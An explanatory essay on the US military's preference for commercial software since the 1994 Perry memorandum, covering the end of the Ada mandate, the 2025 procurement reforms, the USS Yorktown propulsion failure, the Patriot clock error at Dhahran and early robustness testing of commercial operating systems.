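# Commercial off-the-shelf software in US defense: its reliability record and what it implies for frontier AI models

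## Commercial software and the 1994 reform that made it the Pentagon's first choice

Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software is software that companies sell to the general market and that the military uses with little or no change, such as the Windows operating system on an office computer at an air base. Contractors write custom software, such as the program that steers a particular missile, to meet one military customer's requirements. Since 1994 the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has had standing orders to look for a commercial product first and to commission custom work only if none will do. The orders also applied to other goods, including spare parts and cookies. They now cover the general-purpose AI models that the armed forces license from private companies.

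*Commercial Item Acquisition* (2000), a guide for the department's program managers, defines a COTS product as one that the public can buy, lease or license, that exists in many identical copies, and that the buyer uses without modifying its internals. The vendor must sell it for profit, support it, decide how it develops and keep the intellectual property. Because the buyer cannot modify the internals, it has to wait for the vendor to issue a patch, a change that repairs or secures a product already in use, such as a security update on a home computer. The vendor also sets the end of support, the date after which patches for a version stop. The buyer can still write glue code, which connects the product to the rest of a system, for instance a routine that feeds a radar's readings into a commercial database.

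Before 1994 the department relied on military specifications, configuration control and operational testing. A military specification is a government document that prescribes how a manufacturer must make or test a product, rather than what the product must do. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, gives the example of an electrical circuit in *Acquisition Reform* (1994). A specification describes the kind of wire, and a companion standard describes how to fasten it and which tests to run on the circuit. The department also had configuration control over much of what it bought, meaning it could decide which version of a design was in use and who could change it. If a radio maker has to ask a Navy office before swapping one chip for another, the Navy has configuration control of the radio. In operational testing, a system's real users tried it in realistic conditions before the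 military fielded it. The 2000 guide describes a program in which users halted deployment at this stage because they disliked the look and feel of a commercial item.

### Buying to specification

By the early 1990s there were about 30,000 military specifications and standards. In *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?* (1998), William McNally, an Air Force lieutenant colonel with long experience as a contracting officer, traced them to equipment that had failed soldiers in the field. In one of his examples, a German armored division on its way to Stalingrad in 1942 could move only 42 of its 104 tanks because mice had eaten the wiring insulation in the rest. Problems like this led to specifications for rodent-resistant insulation. GAO gave further purposes: making products work together, guarding against fraud by contractors, and letting companies compete to supply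 the same part.

The trouble came mostly from how officials wrote and applied the documents. One specification cited another, which cited a third, and a contractor could end up bound by all of them. Officials copied requirements from old contracts because what had worked before felt safe, or because they feared blame for leaving something out. McNally mentions a specification for white gloves that led a manufacturer to set up a separate assembly line and charge $32 a pair, although it sold nearly identical gloves to the public for $20. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) mentions 700-page contracts for chocolate-chip cookies.

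The system did more harm in electronics than in the gloves and cookies that newspapers wrote about. Motorola ran two plants in Phoenix, a world-class one for commercial customers and an obsolete one for defense. An industry association put the overhead of defense work at two to three times that of commercial work. A design cycle took three or four years for commercial technology and eight to ten for the department, so many systems, in McNally's account, were out of date by the time they reached the troops. Engineers often could not use an ordinary commercial chip because nobody had data on how it behaved in heat, cold and vibration. They had to consult the military parts lists or put the chip through military qualification tests.

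Software had its own rule. According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), the department created the programming language Ada in the 1970s as its common standard for embedded and mission-critical software. Embedded software runs inside a machine such as a missile or a radar. Magnus Kempe's questions to the head of the department's Ada office, in *End of Mandate Q&A with AJPO Director Hamilton* (1997), attribute Ada's creation to the number of languages in use and the high cost of maintenance. Directive 3405.1, which the National Academies' *DOD Draft Software Management Policy Directive* dates to 2 April 1987, required Ada, and a project that wanted to write new code in another language needed a waiver.

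### The memorandum of 29 June 1994

In August 1993 the Department of Defense set up a team to review its specifications. The team reported in April 1994 with 24 recommendations. That June William Perry, the secretary of defense, accepted the main ones in a memorandum to the whole department, *Specifications & Standards* (1994), which people in the trade soon called the Perry memo. The memo does not contain the word "software", but it applied to software because it covered new systems, major modifications, upgrades and commercial items "for programs in any acquisition category".

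Its central clause sets an order of preference. Officials must use a performance specification, which states the results a product must achieve and how to verify them, but leaves the method open. For a ship's chart display, the specification would set how many contacts the screen must show and how fast, and leave the programming language and processor to the supplier. If a performance specification is not practicable, they must use a non-government standard, such as one published by an industry association. Military specifications come third, "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver".

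The official who approved a program's move from one stage to the next could grant the waiver, and for the largest programs the service's acquisition executive could. One waiver could cover a whole class of items for up to two years. Reorders of items already in the inventory needed none, and naval nuclear propulsion had separate arrangements. Perry also limited cross-references, so that documents below the first layer cited in an equipment specification became guidance unless the contract named them directly. Contractors could propose industry practices in place of the military specifications in new contracts worth $100,000 or more, and in existing contracts worth $500,000 or more with substantial work still to do. Program managers had to challenge the requirements themselves, because "the problem of unique military systems does not begin with the standards".

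Two shorter clauses gave contractors more responsibility for their products. Under the clause on configuration control, the government was, as far as practicable, to keep control "of the functional and performance requirements only" and give contractors responsibility for the detailed design. The clause on oversight required the services to reduce direct government supervision. They were to use process controls and non-government standards in place of testing and inspection during development or production, and in place of the military's own quality assurance systems. With process controls, a manufacturer monitors the steps of its own production, where before a government inspector might have examined the goods.

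Together, these clauses gave suppliers control of the design and much of the responsibility for proving that it works. A supplier may decide how a product works inside and may change it later, as long as it still performs the stated functions. The evidence that it does comes largely from the supplier's own controls. Colleen Preston, the deputy under secretary in charge of acquisition reform, told Government Executive that companies would be "bearing a lot more risk". They do bear more financial risk, since a contractor who chooses a poor design may have to pay for a better one. But the crew bears the consequences of a failure at sea, like the one that stopped the cruiser USS Yorktown in 1997. The oversight clause names only development and production testing, so operational testing remained as a safeguard.

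For COTS software, the transfer went further than the wording suggests, because the vendor of a commercial product works for the market, while a contractor works for the government. According to the *Commercial Item Acquisition* guide, vendors build what they expect to sell to the most users, and may remove a feature that a military program depends on. Program managers have "little insight into how the commercial items are put together", including how software handles errors. Much of the technical data exists only in the heads of the engineers who built the product. Because vendors released new versions every 18 months or less, programs had to keep re-evaluating the product for as long as they ran.

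Perry's memorandum reserved control over what a product must do for the government, but even that control weakened in practice. The guide advises managers to adapt their requirements to what the market offers and warns them against having the product modified. Most programs that had insisted on modifications regretted it. One that refused them delivered a basic capability in 90 days, for 20 percent of the cost of an earlier failed attempt at the same system. The advice is sound for a manager, but it also lets the vendor's idea of what the general customer wants shape the military requirement.

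### What Congress added

Perry's memorandum was an internal order that a later secretary could have withdrawn. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 put the preference for commercial products into law for the whole federal government. That preference still binds the department through section 3453 of title 10 of the US Code, according to MITRE's *Leveraging Streamlined Acquisition* (2025). The act also simplified small purchases and authorized five pilot programs for buying commercially derived items such as jet aircraft and engines, according to the White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*.

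The act widened the definition of a commercial product. According to the guide's paraphrase of the federal purchasing regulation, an item is commercial if people customarily use it for nongovernmental purposes and a company has sold, leased or licensed it to the general public, has offered to do so, or will do so. It remains commercial if the seller makes modifications that are customary in the market, or minor ones to meet a federal requirement. Installation, repair and training also count if the seller offers them to the public on similar terms.

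This is a much looser category than COTS. A product can qualify even if no member of the public has bought it yet, or if it has been modified for a single federal customer. The guide warns that program managers confuse the two categories, and describes a contractor who claimed to be building dozens of commercial items into a system. After delivery, these turned out to be little more than the contractor's own tools and scripts, and the program could not reconstruct its system without the contractor's long-term help.

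Sellers of commercial items also no longer had to disclose their costs. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act, a contractor negotiating a large contract without adequate price competition has to give the government accurate, complete and current cost data. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 explains that the purpose is to give the government the same information that the contractor has. McNally lists detailed cost and pricing data among the requirements that the 1994 act removed for commercial products. Officials then had to judge prices by looking at the market, and the guide found that many had little experience of doing so. One program's financial managers could not work out a fair price for changes to a commercial item because they had no similar contract to compare it with. But most programs found a much wider choice of fairly cheap products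 once they stopped asking for cost data.

The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, officially the Information Technology Management Reform Act, dealt with how agencies manage the computers and software they buy. It requires them to treat information technology as a capital investment, and it created the post of chief information officer. The Pentagon's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* says the act's focus on compliance has come at the expense of outcomes, though the department is seeking more freedom under the same law.

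### The Ada rule and its end

For almost three years after the Perry memorandum, the department ran two software policies side by side. A memorandum of 26 August 1994, which Mitch Bassman (1994) copied in full to an online newsgroup, explains how they fitted together. The department would use COTS software whenever it met the requirement. When no such product existed and the department had to develop its own, the code had to be in Ada. A contractor could propose another language, but had to show it would cost less over the software's whole life.

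The August memorandum also clarified whether using Ada, the compulsory language, now required a waiver. The question arose because most references to Ada cited its military standard number, MIL-STD-1815A, and Perry had just made military standards a last resort. The memorandum's signers, Noel Longuemare and Emmett Paige, pointed out that Ada was also an American national standard and an international one, so contracts could cite those numbers and comply with both policies.

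Longuemare and Paige defended Ada as a language with features that support real-time and safety-critical systems, and the department required it for new code of its own. But if a program manager found a commercial product that did the job, the rule did not apply, regardless of which language the vendor had used or how it had tested the product.

It was not settled whether Ada made weapons more reliable. The National Research Council committee concluded that a vigorous Ada program would improve the reliability and performance of warfighting systems, and recommended that the Defense Department keep using the language in them. In its executive summary, the committee criticized the existing rule, which covered all software the department maintained. It also criticized a plan to stop investing in Ada technology by the end of 1997, since requiring a language makes little sense once its tools decline.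 Many suppliers wanted the rule repealed. In the trade press, John Keller quoted a marketing director at one electronics firm who said "It's about time" about the prospect of repeal, and described a decade-long fight between designers and policy makers.

Paige ended the Ada requirement on 29 April 1997 with a memorandum, *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (1997). In *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, the defense official Linda Brown (1997) explained that it removed both the requirement and the need for waivers, and left the choice of language to engineering analysis. Kempe (1997), in *Ada Waivers No Longer Required by US DoD*, quotes the factors this analysis should weigh: "life-cycle costs, risks, and potential for interoperability". By June the Air Force had issued its own order to carry out the change. The department had given up the only language rule it imposed on its own code, which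 went against the committee's advice on weapons.

### The case for the reform, and the objections

Perry's first argument was about cost. Defense procurement spending had fallen by 70 percent since 1985, McNally reports, and Perry told Government Executive that the department could not afford "the cost of a separate defense industrial sector". The White House also argued for a single industrial base. It wanted factories that could make both small runs of military equipment and large runs of similar commercial equipment, so that the armed forces would benefit from the prices and pace of the civilian market. The strongest argument was probably about technology, and it is hard to dispute for software and electronics. Commercial firms were moving faster than the department could, so a military that insisted on its own designs would get older ones. The 1991 Gulf War provided some evidence for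 buying commercial products. McNally notes that many commercial components used in the war, from semiconductors to satellite navigation sets, matched or beat their military counterparts at a much lower price.

Estimates of the savings varied widely. Government Executive predicted close to $1 billion a year, while a July 1994 Los Angeles Times editorial, *Is This the End of the $400 Hammer?*, cited analysts who thought up to $12 billion was possible. The editorial also reported that Perry expected to save $700 million on electronics for a single type of Army helicopter, but GAO gave that figure for electronics in general. GAO found that officials had no reliable data on costs or savings to support the claims. The team whose report Perry adopted had been told to quantify the benefits of its recommendations, but it gave dollar figures for only two of the 24.

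GAO reported that the department had been trying to cut its reliance on military specifications for over 20 years "with only modest success". It compared the 24 recommendations with eight earlier reports going back to 1977 and found that 17 of them, including 10 of the 13 principal ones, had been made before. Even the preference for performance specifications had been policy for several years. GAO acknowledged that the 1994 program went further than its predecessors, with a detailed plan and the secretary's endorsement from the start. But it questioned whether anyone would be able to tell if the program worked, because most of the proposed indicators counted documents or recorded whether some event had taken place.

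The department went on to measure the reform by counting documents. The White House reported that the Air Force's new infrared satellite system had gone from 150 required specifications to two, and a Navy missile from 104 to six. McNally lists similar reductions in the Air Force, including a drop from 200 to five for depot maintenance of the C-130 transport. He also cites more than $2 billion in savings and avoided costs, a figure he calls anecdotal. None of these numbers shows whether the equipment worked. McNally proposed comparing the performance and reliability of parts bought under the new specifications with those bought under the old, but he knew of nobody doing it. Because the department never collected reliability figures under the policy, later buyers of commercial software had little to go on except individual failures.

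McNally supported the memorandum but called the services' implementation of it "overzealous". Perry had allowed military specifications where they were justified, but by McNally's account the Army had an unwritten rule that program managers who wanted approval should not include any. Managers got around this by pasting the text of a specification into the contract without its label, or by listing it "for guidance only". Suppliers then had to guess what was required. The department also canceled standards faster than anyone could replace them, and an aerospace industry association complained that the cancellations included documents defining as much as a third of the parts on most aircraft. Some of this rests on what managers told McNally when he taught at a defense acquisition college, so it is better evidence of the mood at the time than of how common these practices were. The report of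 a workshop held by the National Academies in 2000 gives his account some support. It called the results of Perry's policy positive in many areas of procurement, but recorded concern about standards for materials and processes and attributed that concern to differing interpretations of the directive.

The objection most relevant to software is about testing. A performance specification lets the contractor choose the test procedure, and McNally thought the higher risk might offset some of the savings. Commercial parts also sometimes needed harder tests than their makers usually ran, and test results were not always published. One government organization tested a type of commercial power converter and planned to publish the results on the web, but dropped the plan; vendors of commercial hardware had been threatening lawsuits to keep such results private. McNally wanted industry to insist collectively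 on publication, though an individual vendor has little reason to agree to it.

### The preference renewed in 2025

Three decades later, the government decided that its officials were still buying too much custom work. In *Executive Order 14271* of 15 April 2025, Trump (2025) accused earlier administrations of evading the 1994 act and ordered agencies to buy commercial products and services "to the maximum extent practicable". A contracting officer who wants something non-commercial must now explain why, attach market research and a price analysis, and get written approval from a senior procurement executive. Agencies report every year to the White House budget office. Perry's earlier rule had required a waiver for a military specification, not for the custom product itself.

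The department issued its own instructions on 27 May. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon guidance clamps down on procurement of non-commercial products* (2025) reports that the approval rule applies to purchases of $250,000 or more, and that procurement executives may delegate approval only to generals, admirals and senior civilian executives. John Tenaglia, who signed the guidance, also warned against "casting truly non-commercial products or services as 'commercial'" to benefit from the easier rules. His warning suggests that people are still tempted to exploit the loose 1994 definition. A later budget office memorandum, OMB's *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services*, asked agencies to report the number and value of their recent non-commercial contracts by 4 May 2026.

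Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, had already signed an order specific to software on 6 March 2025, the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025). It makes a fast-track procedure, the Software Acquisition Pathway, the preferred route for all software development in weapon and business systems. Programs on that route buy by default through the commercial solutions opening, in which the department describes a problem and companies propose answers, and the "other transaction", an agreement outside most of the ordinary procurement rules. Hegseth also barred the services from adding restrictive guidance beyond what statute requires.

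In November 2025 the department issued the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* and three more memoranda, which are listed in its release *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*. Under the strategy, the department considers commercial products by default and gives priority to equipment that arrives sooner "even when they do not meet every requirement". The strategy also seeks to narrow the use of the Truth in Negotiations Act, on the theory that competition will control prices and maintain quality. The technological argument for buying commercial products has, if anything, grown stronger since Perry's day. Commercial firms lead in 11 of the 14 technology areas that the department regards as critical, including AI, according to Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*.

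Moshe Schwartz, a specialist in defense acquisition, reacted to the strategy much as GAO had to the program of 1994. Its ideas "are not new", he wrote, and buying commercial was already policy. But the strategy goes further on testing than Perry's 1994 memorandum, which cut back government testing during development and production. The strategy reduces central oversight of testing generally and returns it, for most programs, to the military departments, while promising to spend more on test ranges and testing staff. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has gone further still, in a memorandum that ExecutiveGov describes. He pushes the service's testers to assess software throughout its development and to accept test data directly from vendors.

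## The USS Yorktown failure of 1997

A little over two years after the Perry memorandum, the Navy began to replace the 1960s-era control consoles on the USS Yorktown, a missile cruiser, with a network of PCs. The PCs ran Windows NT 4.0, a Microsoft operating system for office desktops and servers. On 21 September 1997 a sailor typed a zero into one of the ship's control programs, and the Yorktown lost propulsion for more than two and a half hours. This is probably the most famous failure of commercial software in the US military, but it is a poor example because the program that failed was not strictly a commercial product.

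### The Smart Ship program

The Yorktown was the test ship for Smart Ship, an idea of Admiral Jeremy Boorda, the chief of naval operations. According to *Navy: Calibration flaw crashed Yorktown LAN* (1998), an article in the trade newspaper Government Computer News (GCN), Boorda wanted to save money by putting fewer sailors on each ship without making it less safe. A fleet spokesman quoted in Stutz's *Sunk by Windows NT* (1998) said Smart Ship was also meant to improve combat readiness.

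Route Fifty's *PCs let crew of USS Yorktown run a tight ship* (1997) describes 30 ruggedized PCs on a fiber-optic network. They ran the bridge, plotted the ship's course, tracked fires and flooding, and monitored the engines. The bridge watch fell from 13 sailors to three, and one quartermaster learned the new system in only a couple of hours. The ship's training director said new sailors had been pointing and clicking since they were eight. Familiarity was one reason for choosing Windows, and the ship's electronics officer also cited reliability, low cost and ease of integration.

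The ship carried 306 enlisted sailors and 22 officers on a five-month counternarcotics voyage in the Caribbean, down from 350 and 26, according to Nextgov's *Navy's 'Smart Ship' passes tests* (1997). Other accounts put the crew reduction between 10 and 15 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Sailors, More Sensors For Navy Ships* reports that the damage-control force, which fights fires and plugs holes, went from 124 to 64. That drop of 60 is more than the 52 jobs the article says the ship lost altogether, so some of those sailors must have moved to other duties.

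The equipment cost $8 million, and estimates of the annual savings differ by a factor of nine. Nextgov reports the Navy's estimate of $25 million a year, while *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (Slabodkin, 1998) gives a little over $2.8 million. The crew was reduced by 48 people, so the higher figure would mean saving more than $500,000 a year per person removed, and the lower one about $58,000. The lower figure is far more plausible, and would still have paid for the equipment in about three years. But the ship's captain, Commander Eric Sweigard, credited new policies and procedures as well as commercial products, so not all of the savings came from the computers.

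Canadian Aviation Electronics (CAE), a Toronto company, supplied the Yorktown's Standard Monitoring Control System, which monitored and controlled the ship's propulsion, fuel and electrical machinery. Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* reports that CAE normally took about three years to complete such a project but finished this one in eight months. Roger Baker, a marketing manager at CAE, said that the ship went to sea "without formal testing and software certification".

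Yet the Navy's operational testers had assessed the ship in March 1997, noted no major deficiencies and recommended the system for other vessels. Operational testing was the safeguard that Perry's reform had left in place, and it missed a fault that one keystroke could trigger. Testers who watch a crew do its normal work are unlikely to see a value that nobody normally enters. Two days before the failure, the Atlantic Fleet's surface force also reported that the Yorktown met all its mission requirements. The Navy secretary toured the ship three days after the failure and graded it excellent. On 17 October the fleet's commander approved a final report on the project that did not mention the failure.

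### What happened on 21 September

The Yorktown was on maneuvers off Cape Charles, Virginia. Its monitoring system did not show that one of the fuel valves was closed. The system normally reported a valve's position without calibration, so a petty officer tried to correct the reading by hand and, in Sweigard's words, "started playing with the data". The petty officer entered a zero in a field of the Remote Data Base Manager, a program within the monitoring system.

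The software then tried to divide by that zero. Vice Admiral Henry Giffin, who commanded the surface force, wrote in a 24 October memorandum obtained by Slabodkin that the database overflowed and crashed every console on the network, along with the remote terminals, the 27 machines that ran the monitoring system. According to *Smart ship* (Rhea, 1998), the engines had once been controlled from the engine room but were now controlled over the network. When the network went down, the crew lost control of propulsion.

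The ship was dead in the water for about two hours and 45 minutes. CAE says it responded within two hours of the ship's call for help, with a workaround that let the crew restart the control system. A petty officer on the Yorktown later told GCN that the crew need only change the zero to any other number "and everything comes right back up".

The published accounts do not explain how the division by zero led to an overflow, or how the failure spread to every machine. A division by zero normally stops a single program or produces an error message, and does not fill up a database. The accounts variously describe a database overflow, a database overload and a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than will fit. Most likely the machines shared the database and each one failed when it used the same bad value, which would explain why correcting one number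 revived them all.

### Towing and earlier breakdowns

The Navy's chief critic was Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer at its Atlantic Fleet Technical Support Center in Norfolk who had serviced automated ship controls for 26 years. He attacked the project in the June 1998 issue of Proceedings, the US Naval Institute's magazine, and then in an interview with Slabodkin. According to DiGiorgio, tugs had to tow the Yorktown into Norfolk, repairs at the pier took two days, and the ship had also been towed after earlier failures.

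Fleet officials and Sweigard denied that the ship needed a tow in September, and Sweigard said it reached Norfolk under its own power. Captain Richard Rushton, who had commanded the Yorktown until June 1997, denied that it had ever needed one. In GCN's *Smart Ship inquiry a go*, however, Rushton says the ship came back in September on emergency power, which differs slightly from Sweigard's account. Sweigard is the better witness to the September incident because he was in command at the time. The claim of earlier tows is harder to dismiss, because Ron Redman, a technical official in the Navy's own Aegis program office, also said there had been several. Both sides' figures for the length of the failure may be right, since a ship can get its engines back in under three hours and still need two days of repairs.

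In the memorandum, Giffin called the September incident the only loss of propulsion involving the control system since 2 May 1997, when the Navy froze the software's configuration. That count excludes two earlier losses of propulsion that Rushton acknowledged. Both came from buffer overflows, and each lasted about 30 minutes, according to Rhea. The Navy had started installing the network only in October 1996, so the ship seems to have lost propulsion because of software at least three times in about a year. Rushton said that the crew knew the cause both earlier times and recovered quickly. The Navy therefore knew about this kind of fault before it froze the software.

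### Windows NT, the control program, the operator and the network

DiGiorgio blamed the operating system, saying that putting Windows NT on a warship was "similar to hoping that luck will be in our favor". Redman said that Unix, an older family of operating systems, was better for controlling machinery, and that some of the Yorktown's shutdowns had "resulted from NT". Redman attributed the choice of NT to politics, and an unnamed engineer told Stutz that nobody had really evaluated either system.

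Microsoft denied that NT had caused the failure, Baker said it had played no part, and Rushton said NT had never caused any problem on the ship. All three had interests to protect. Ron Turner, the Navy's deputy chief information officer, who led the official inquiry, said in August 1998 that the failure looked like "a basic programming problem". Turner had less at stake, though his superior had just ordered all new Navy applications to run under NT. The inquiry was due to report that November. The press accounts from November and December rest on interviews with the crew and the supplier rather than on the inquiry's findings.

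The technical argument favors Microsoft. In a student seminar paper, *USS Yorktown*, Lotz (2003) points out that an operating system can catch a division by zero and hand the program an error code, but only the program has the context to decide what to do next. An operating system on one machine also cannot stop 26 others from reading the same bad number. But Gil Young, a network engineer unconnected with the project, was baffled that such an error could bring down one machine running NT, let alone 27. Laboratory tests from around the same time found Windows NT programs crashing on bad input, but they did not cover the Yorktown's software.

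The evidence against the control program is stronger. It accepted a zero in a field where that value would make it fail. David Schreder, a CAE engineer, called the Yorktown's version obsolete by the standards of the company and of foreign navies, and CAE officials said that newer versions would have prevented the overload. As the supplier, CAE had an interest in saying so, but Rushton, on the customer's side, confirmed that production versions of such systems had checks on their data fields and that the Yorktown's did not, "by intention", until the installation was complete. Rushton called this a reasonable risk for a prototype, although the ship had more than 300 people aboard.

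Navy officials gave GCN the weakest of the explanations, that the cause was human error, and they trained the system's operators to bypass a bad field and change the value. According to Baker, the Yorktown's version included a maintenance terminal, which CAE would not normally provide, so that the crew could make adjustments. The petty officer was making such an adjustment. Young thought anyone should be able to type a zero without crashing a computer, "especially if that zero is to represent a closed valve".

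DiGiorgio's criticism of the network is more convincing than the attack on Windows. "There is very little segregation of error when software shares bad data", he told Slabodkin, and the computers had gone down "one after the other". Part of the criticism was unsound. In the Proceedings article, DiGiorgio wrote that a $2.95 calculator returns zero when it divides by zero and keeps working, but a reader objected in GCN's *Letters to the Editor* (1998) that no calculator they had used did so. Redman conceded that the Yorktown had no backup systems and said that later ships would. Litton, which won the contract to equip the other cruisers, planned five separate data routes through each ship. Extra routes protect against fire and battle damage, but not against bad data that reaches every machine intact.

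The failure became known as a Windows problem. Stutz's article was headlined *Sunk by Windows NT*, and GCN's *It's a smart lesson* (1998) recalls that scores of news organizations, including The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, picked up Slabodkin's report. By November GCN's editor had concluded that the fault lay in "bad software design". That fits the evidence, and it changes what the case implies about COTS software, because the missing check was in software written for navies. The commercial part of the system was mostly the PCs and the operating system. CAE had first developed the monitoring system in the early 1990s under a Navy contract. Its control code, largely unchanged since 1993, was in Ada, the language the Pentagon required, and sailors used it through screens supplied by Windows NT.

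### Whether the Navy should have fielded it so fast

DiGiorgio also objected to installing a control system on a warship and fixing the problems as they arose, which he called "a costly and naive process". Commander Craig Madsen, who had commanded the second Smart Ship, the USS Rushmore, defended this method in Proceedings' *Comment and Discussion* (1998). The fleet had fielded Smart Ship in less than three years, and Madsen thought it was worth accepting a series of imperfect prototypes because he preferred a plan that is 80 percent right today to one that is 99 percent right in 20 years.

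In the same letter, Madsen recalls serving on the destroyer USS Paul F. Foster in the late 1970s, when its engine controls also failed and the crew restored the ship's systems because they had drilled in running them by hand. Military controls therefore broke down before Windows too. The incident suggests a drawback of Smart Ship that the savings estimates leave out, because a smaller crew has fewer people to take over when the automation stops.

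The program's later history supports DiGiorgio more than Madsen. Litton's first installation, on the USS Ticonderoga, should have taken nine weeks but took 70, according to Walsh's *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'*. The ship's captain repeatedly reported fundamental problems of software design, late changes and hardware failures. One ship may have cost Litton more than $30 million, on a contract worth just over $120 million for all 27 cruisers. The Navy and the company agreed to cut the work short. Engineers told Walsh that the problem was imposing commercial controls on old ship machinery, especially in a hurry. This is stronger evidence of the risks of COTS than the events of September 1997, because the commercial equipment was central to the design and the hard part was connecting it to the ship.

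### Custom software that failed

Custom software also has failures of this sort, so the Yorktown's failure does not count against commercial software in particular. The clearest evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. The Patriot is an Army air defense system with purpose-built software, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the system kept time.

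When the Patriot's radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then searched only a limited area, called the range gate, around that point. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could engage it.

The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started, as a whole number. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost a little off the end. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds on each tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times:

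3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances assume a target moving at about 2,000 meters per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for the Scud, the final shift would be about 575 meters, and the outcome would be the same. Once a battery had run for about 20 hours, the target fell outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had run for more than 100 hours, so its radar searched the wrong place.

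The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and ran for days. On 11 February, Israeli users sent data that showed a 20 percent shift in the gate after eight hours. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. They did not work out how many hours the system could run before it became useless. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

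The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack, according to GAO. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), drawing on Army documents, reports that the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but reached the battery's computer only after the attack. Both accounts can be true if the software tape took two days to cross the country.

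A milder case came in 2007, on the first overseas deployment of the F-22, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin built for the Air Force. On 11 February, 12 of the aircraft were flying from Hawaii to Japan when a navigation problem forced them to turn back, FlightGlobal reported. According to the Honolulu Advertiser, the fault occurred at the International Date Line and hindered communications, and several pilots tried to restart the system without success. The Air Force would not give the cause. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests that the jump in longitude from west to east triggered the fault, rather than the change of date. In a blog post, *Windows for Warships*, Schneier (2007) mentions the F-22 alongside the Yorktown but notes that nobody had said what operating system the jets used.

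A wider GAO review of software in mission-critical defense systems also found lapses, including ill-defined requirements, inaccurate test models and missing system-level integration tests. One upgrade, at the Cheyenne Mountain command center, was running eight years late.

A handful of notorious cases cannot show whether commercial or custom software fails more often, and McNally found that nobody was collecting the figures that would. The cases do show that software written for one military customer can still contain elementary arithmetic errors. In both the Patriot and Yorktown failures, a number went wrong in a way the installed version was not designed to handle, earlier trouble had given some warning, and better software existed but had not been installed.

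The cases differ most clearly in who had access to the code. The Army's own project office changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and released the clock correction five days after the Israeli data arrived. GAO's auditors later read the programs, down to individual machine instructions, and confirmed the cause. Congress had requested their review after 28 deaths, which no doubt helped them get access. More than a year after the Yorktown's failure, Navy engineers, the supplier and outside specialists were still arguing in the press about whether the operating system, whose code belonged to Microsoft, was involved. But custom software does not always free a service from its supplier. One of the F-22 pilots contacted Lockheed Martin in flight for help, and the company wrote the patch, within 48 hours according to Time.

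## Laboratory tests of commercial operating systems, 1990 to 2020

Most military buyers of COTS software, like the engineers who argued about the Yorktown, cannot read the vendor's code, but they can measure how the product behaves from outside. In the 1990s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, helped pay for two university groups to take such measurements. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Ballista, a tool that calls an operating system's functions with invalid values. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to everyday programs, a method they named fuzz testing. Both groups found that mature commercial products often crashed or froze when given invalid input.

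In *DARPA project probes COTS software testing and hardening*, Dizard quotes Philip Koopman, one of Ballista's leaders, as saying that the agency really wanted "automated tools to improve COTS software so it won't crash". The tools had to work without source code and be cheap, since program managers bought commercial software to save money.

Engineers usually estimate reliability by running software under a typical workload, which seldom includes unusual values (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998, *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*). Methods that examine a program's structure generally need the source code, and they mostly check whether existing code gets run, so they can easily miss a safety check that nobody wrote. *Mutation Testing* (Koopman, 2016) adds that software is typically not robust to invalid or unexpected input unless someone has tested it for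 that.

There were reasonable grounds to expect COTS software to do well. In *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks* (1997), Koopman, Sung and colleagues acknowledged that a widely sold product might have fewer bugs than custom software, because so many customers report them. But they expected it to fail less gracefully, because buyers of desktop software had never forced vendors to do better. They chose operating systems as a fairly optimistic test of COTS software, because thousands of application developers had already been using them and complaining about problems.

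### How Ballista works

An automatic test normally needs a description of what the software should do, and buyers of commercial products often don't have one. Kropp and colleagues used a much cruder standard, that the software should not crash or hang. A tester can check this from outside, using the operating system to detect whether the test program died and a timer to detect whether it hung.

The researchers applied their method to POSIX, a standard set of functions that programs use to ask a Unix-type operating system for services such as reading a file. Each function takes parameters of specific data types, such as an integer or a file name. For each type, the researchers wrote a short list of ordinary and exceptional test values. The integers included 0 (the entry that stopped the Yorktown), 1, −1 and the largest number the machine can hold. The files included one open for reading and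 one that the test had already deleted. The researchers covered 233 functions with 190 values across 20 data types.

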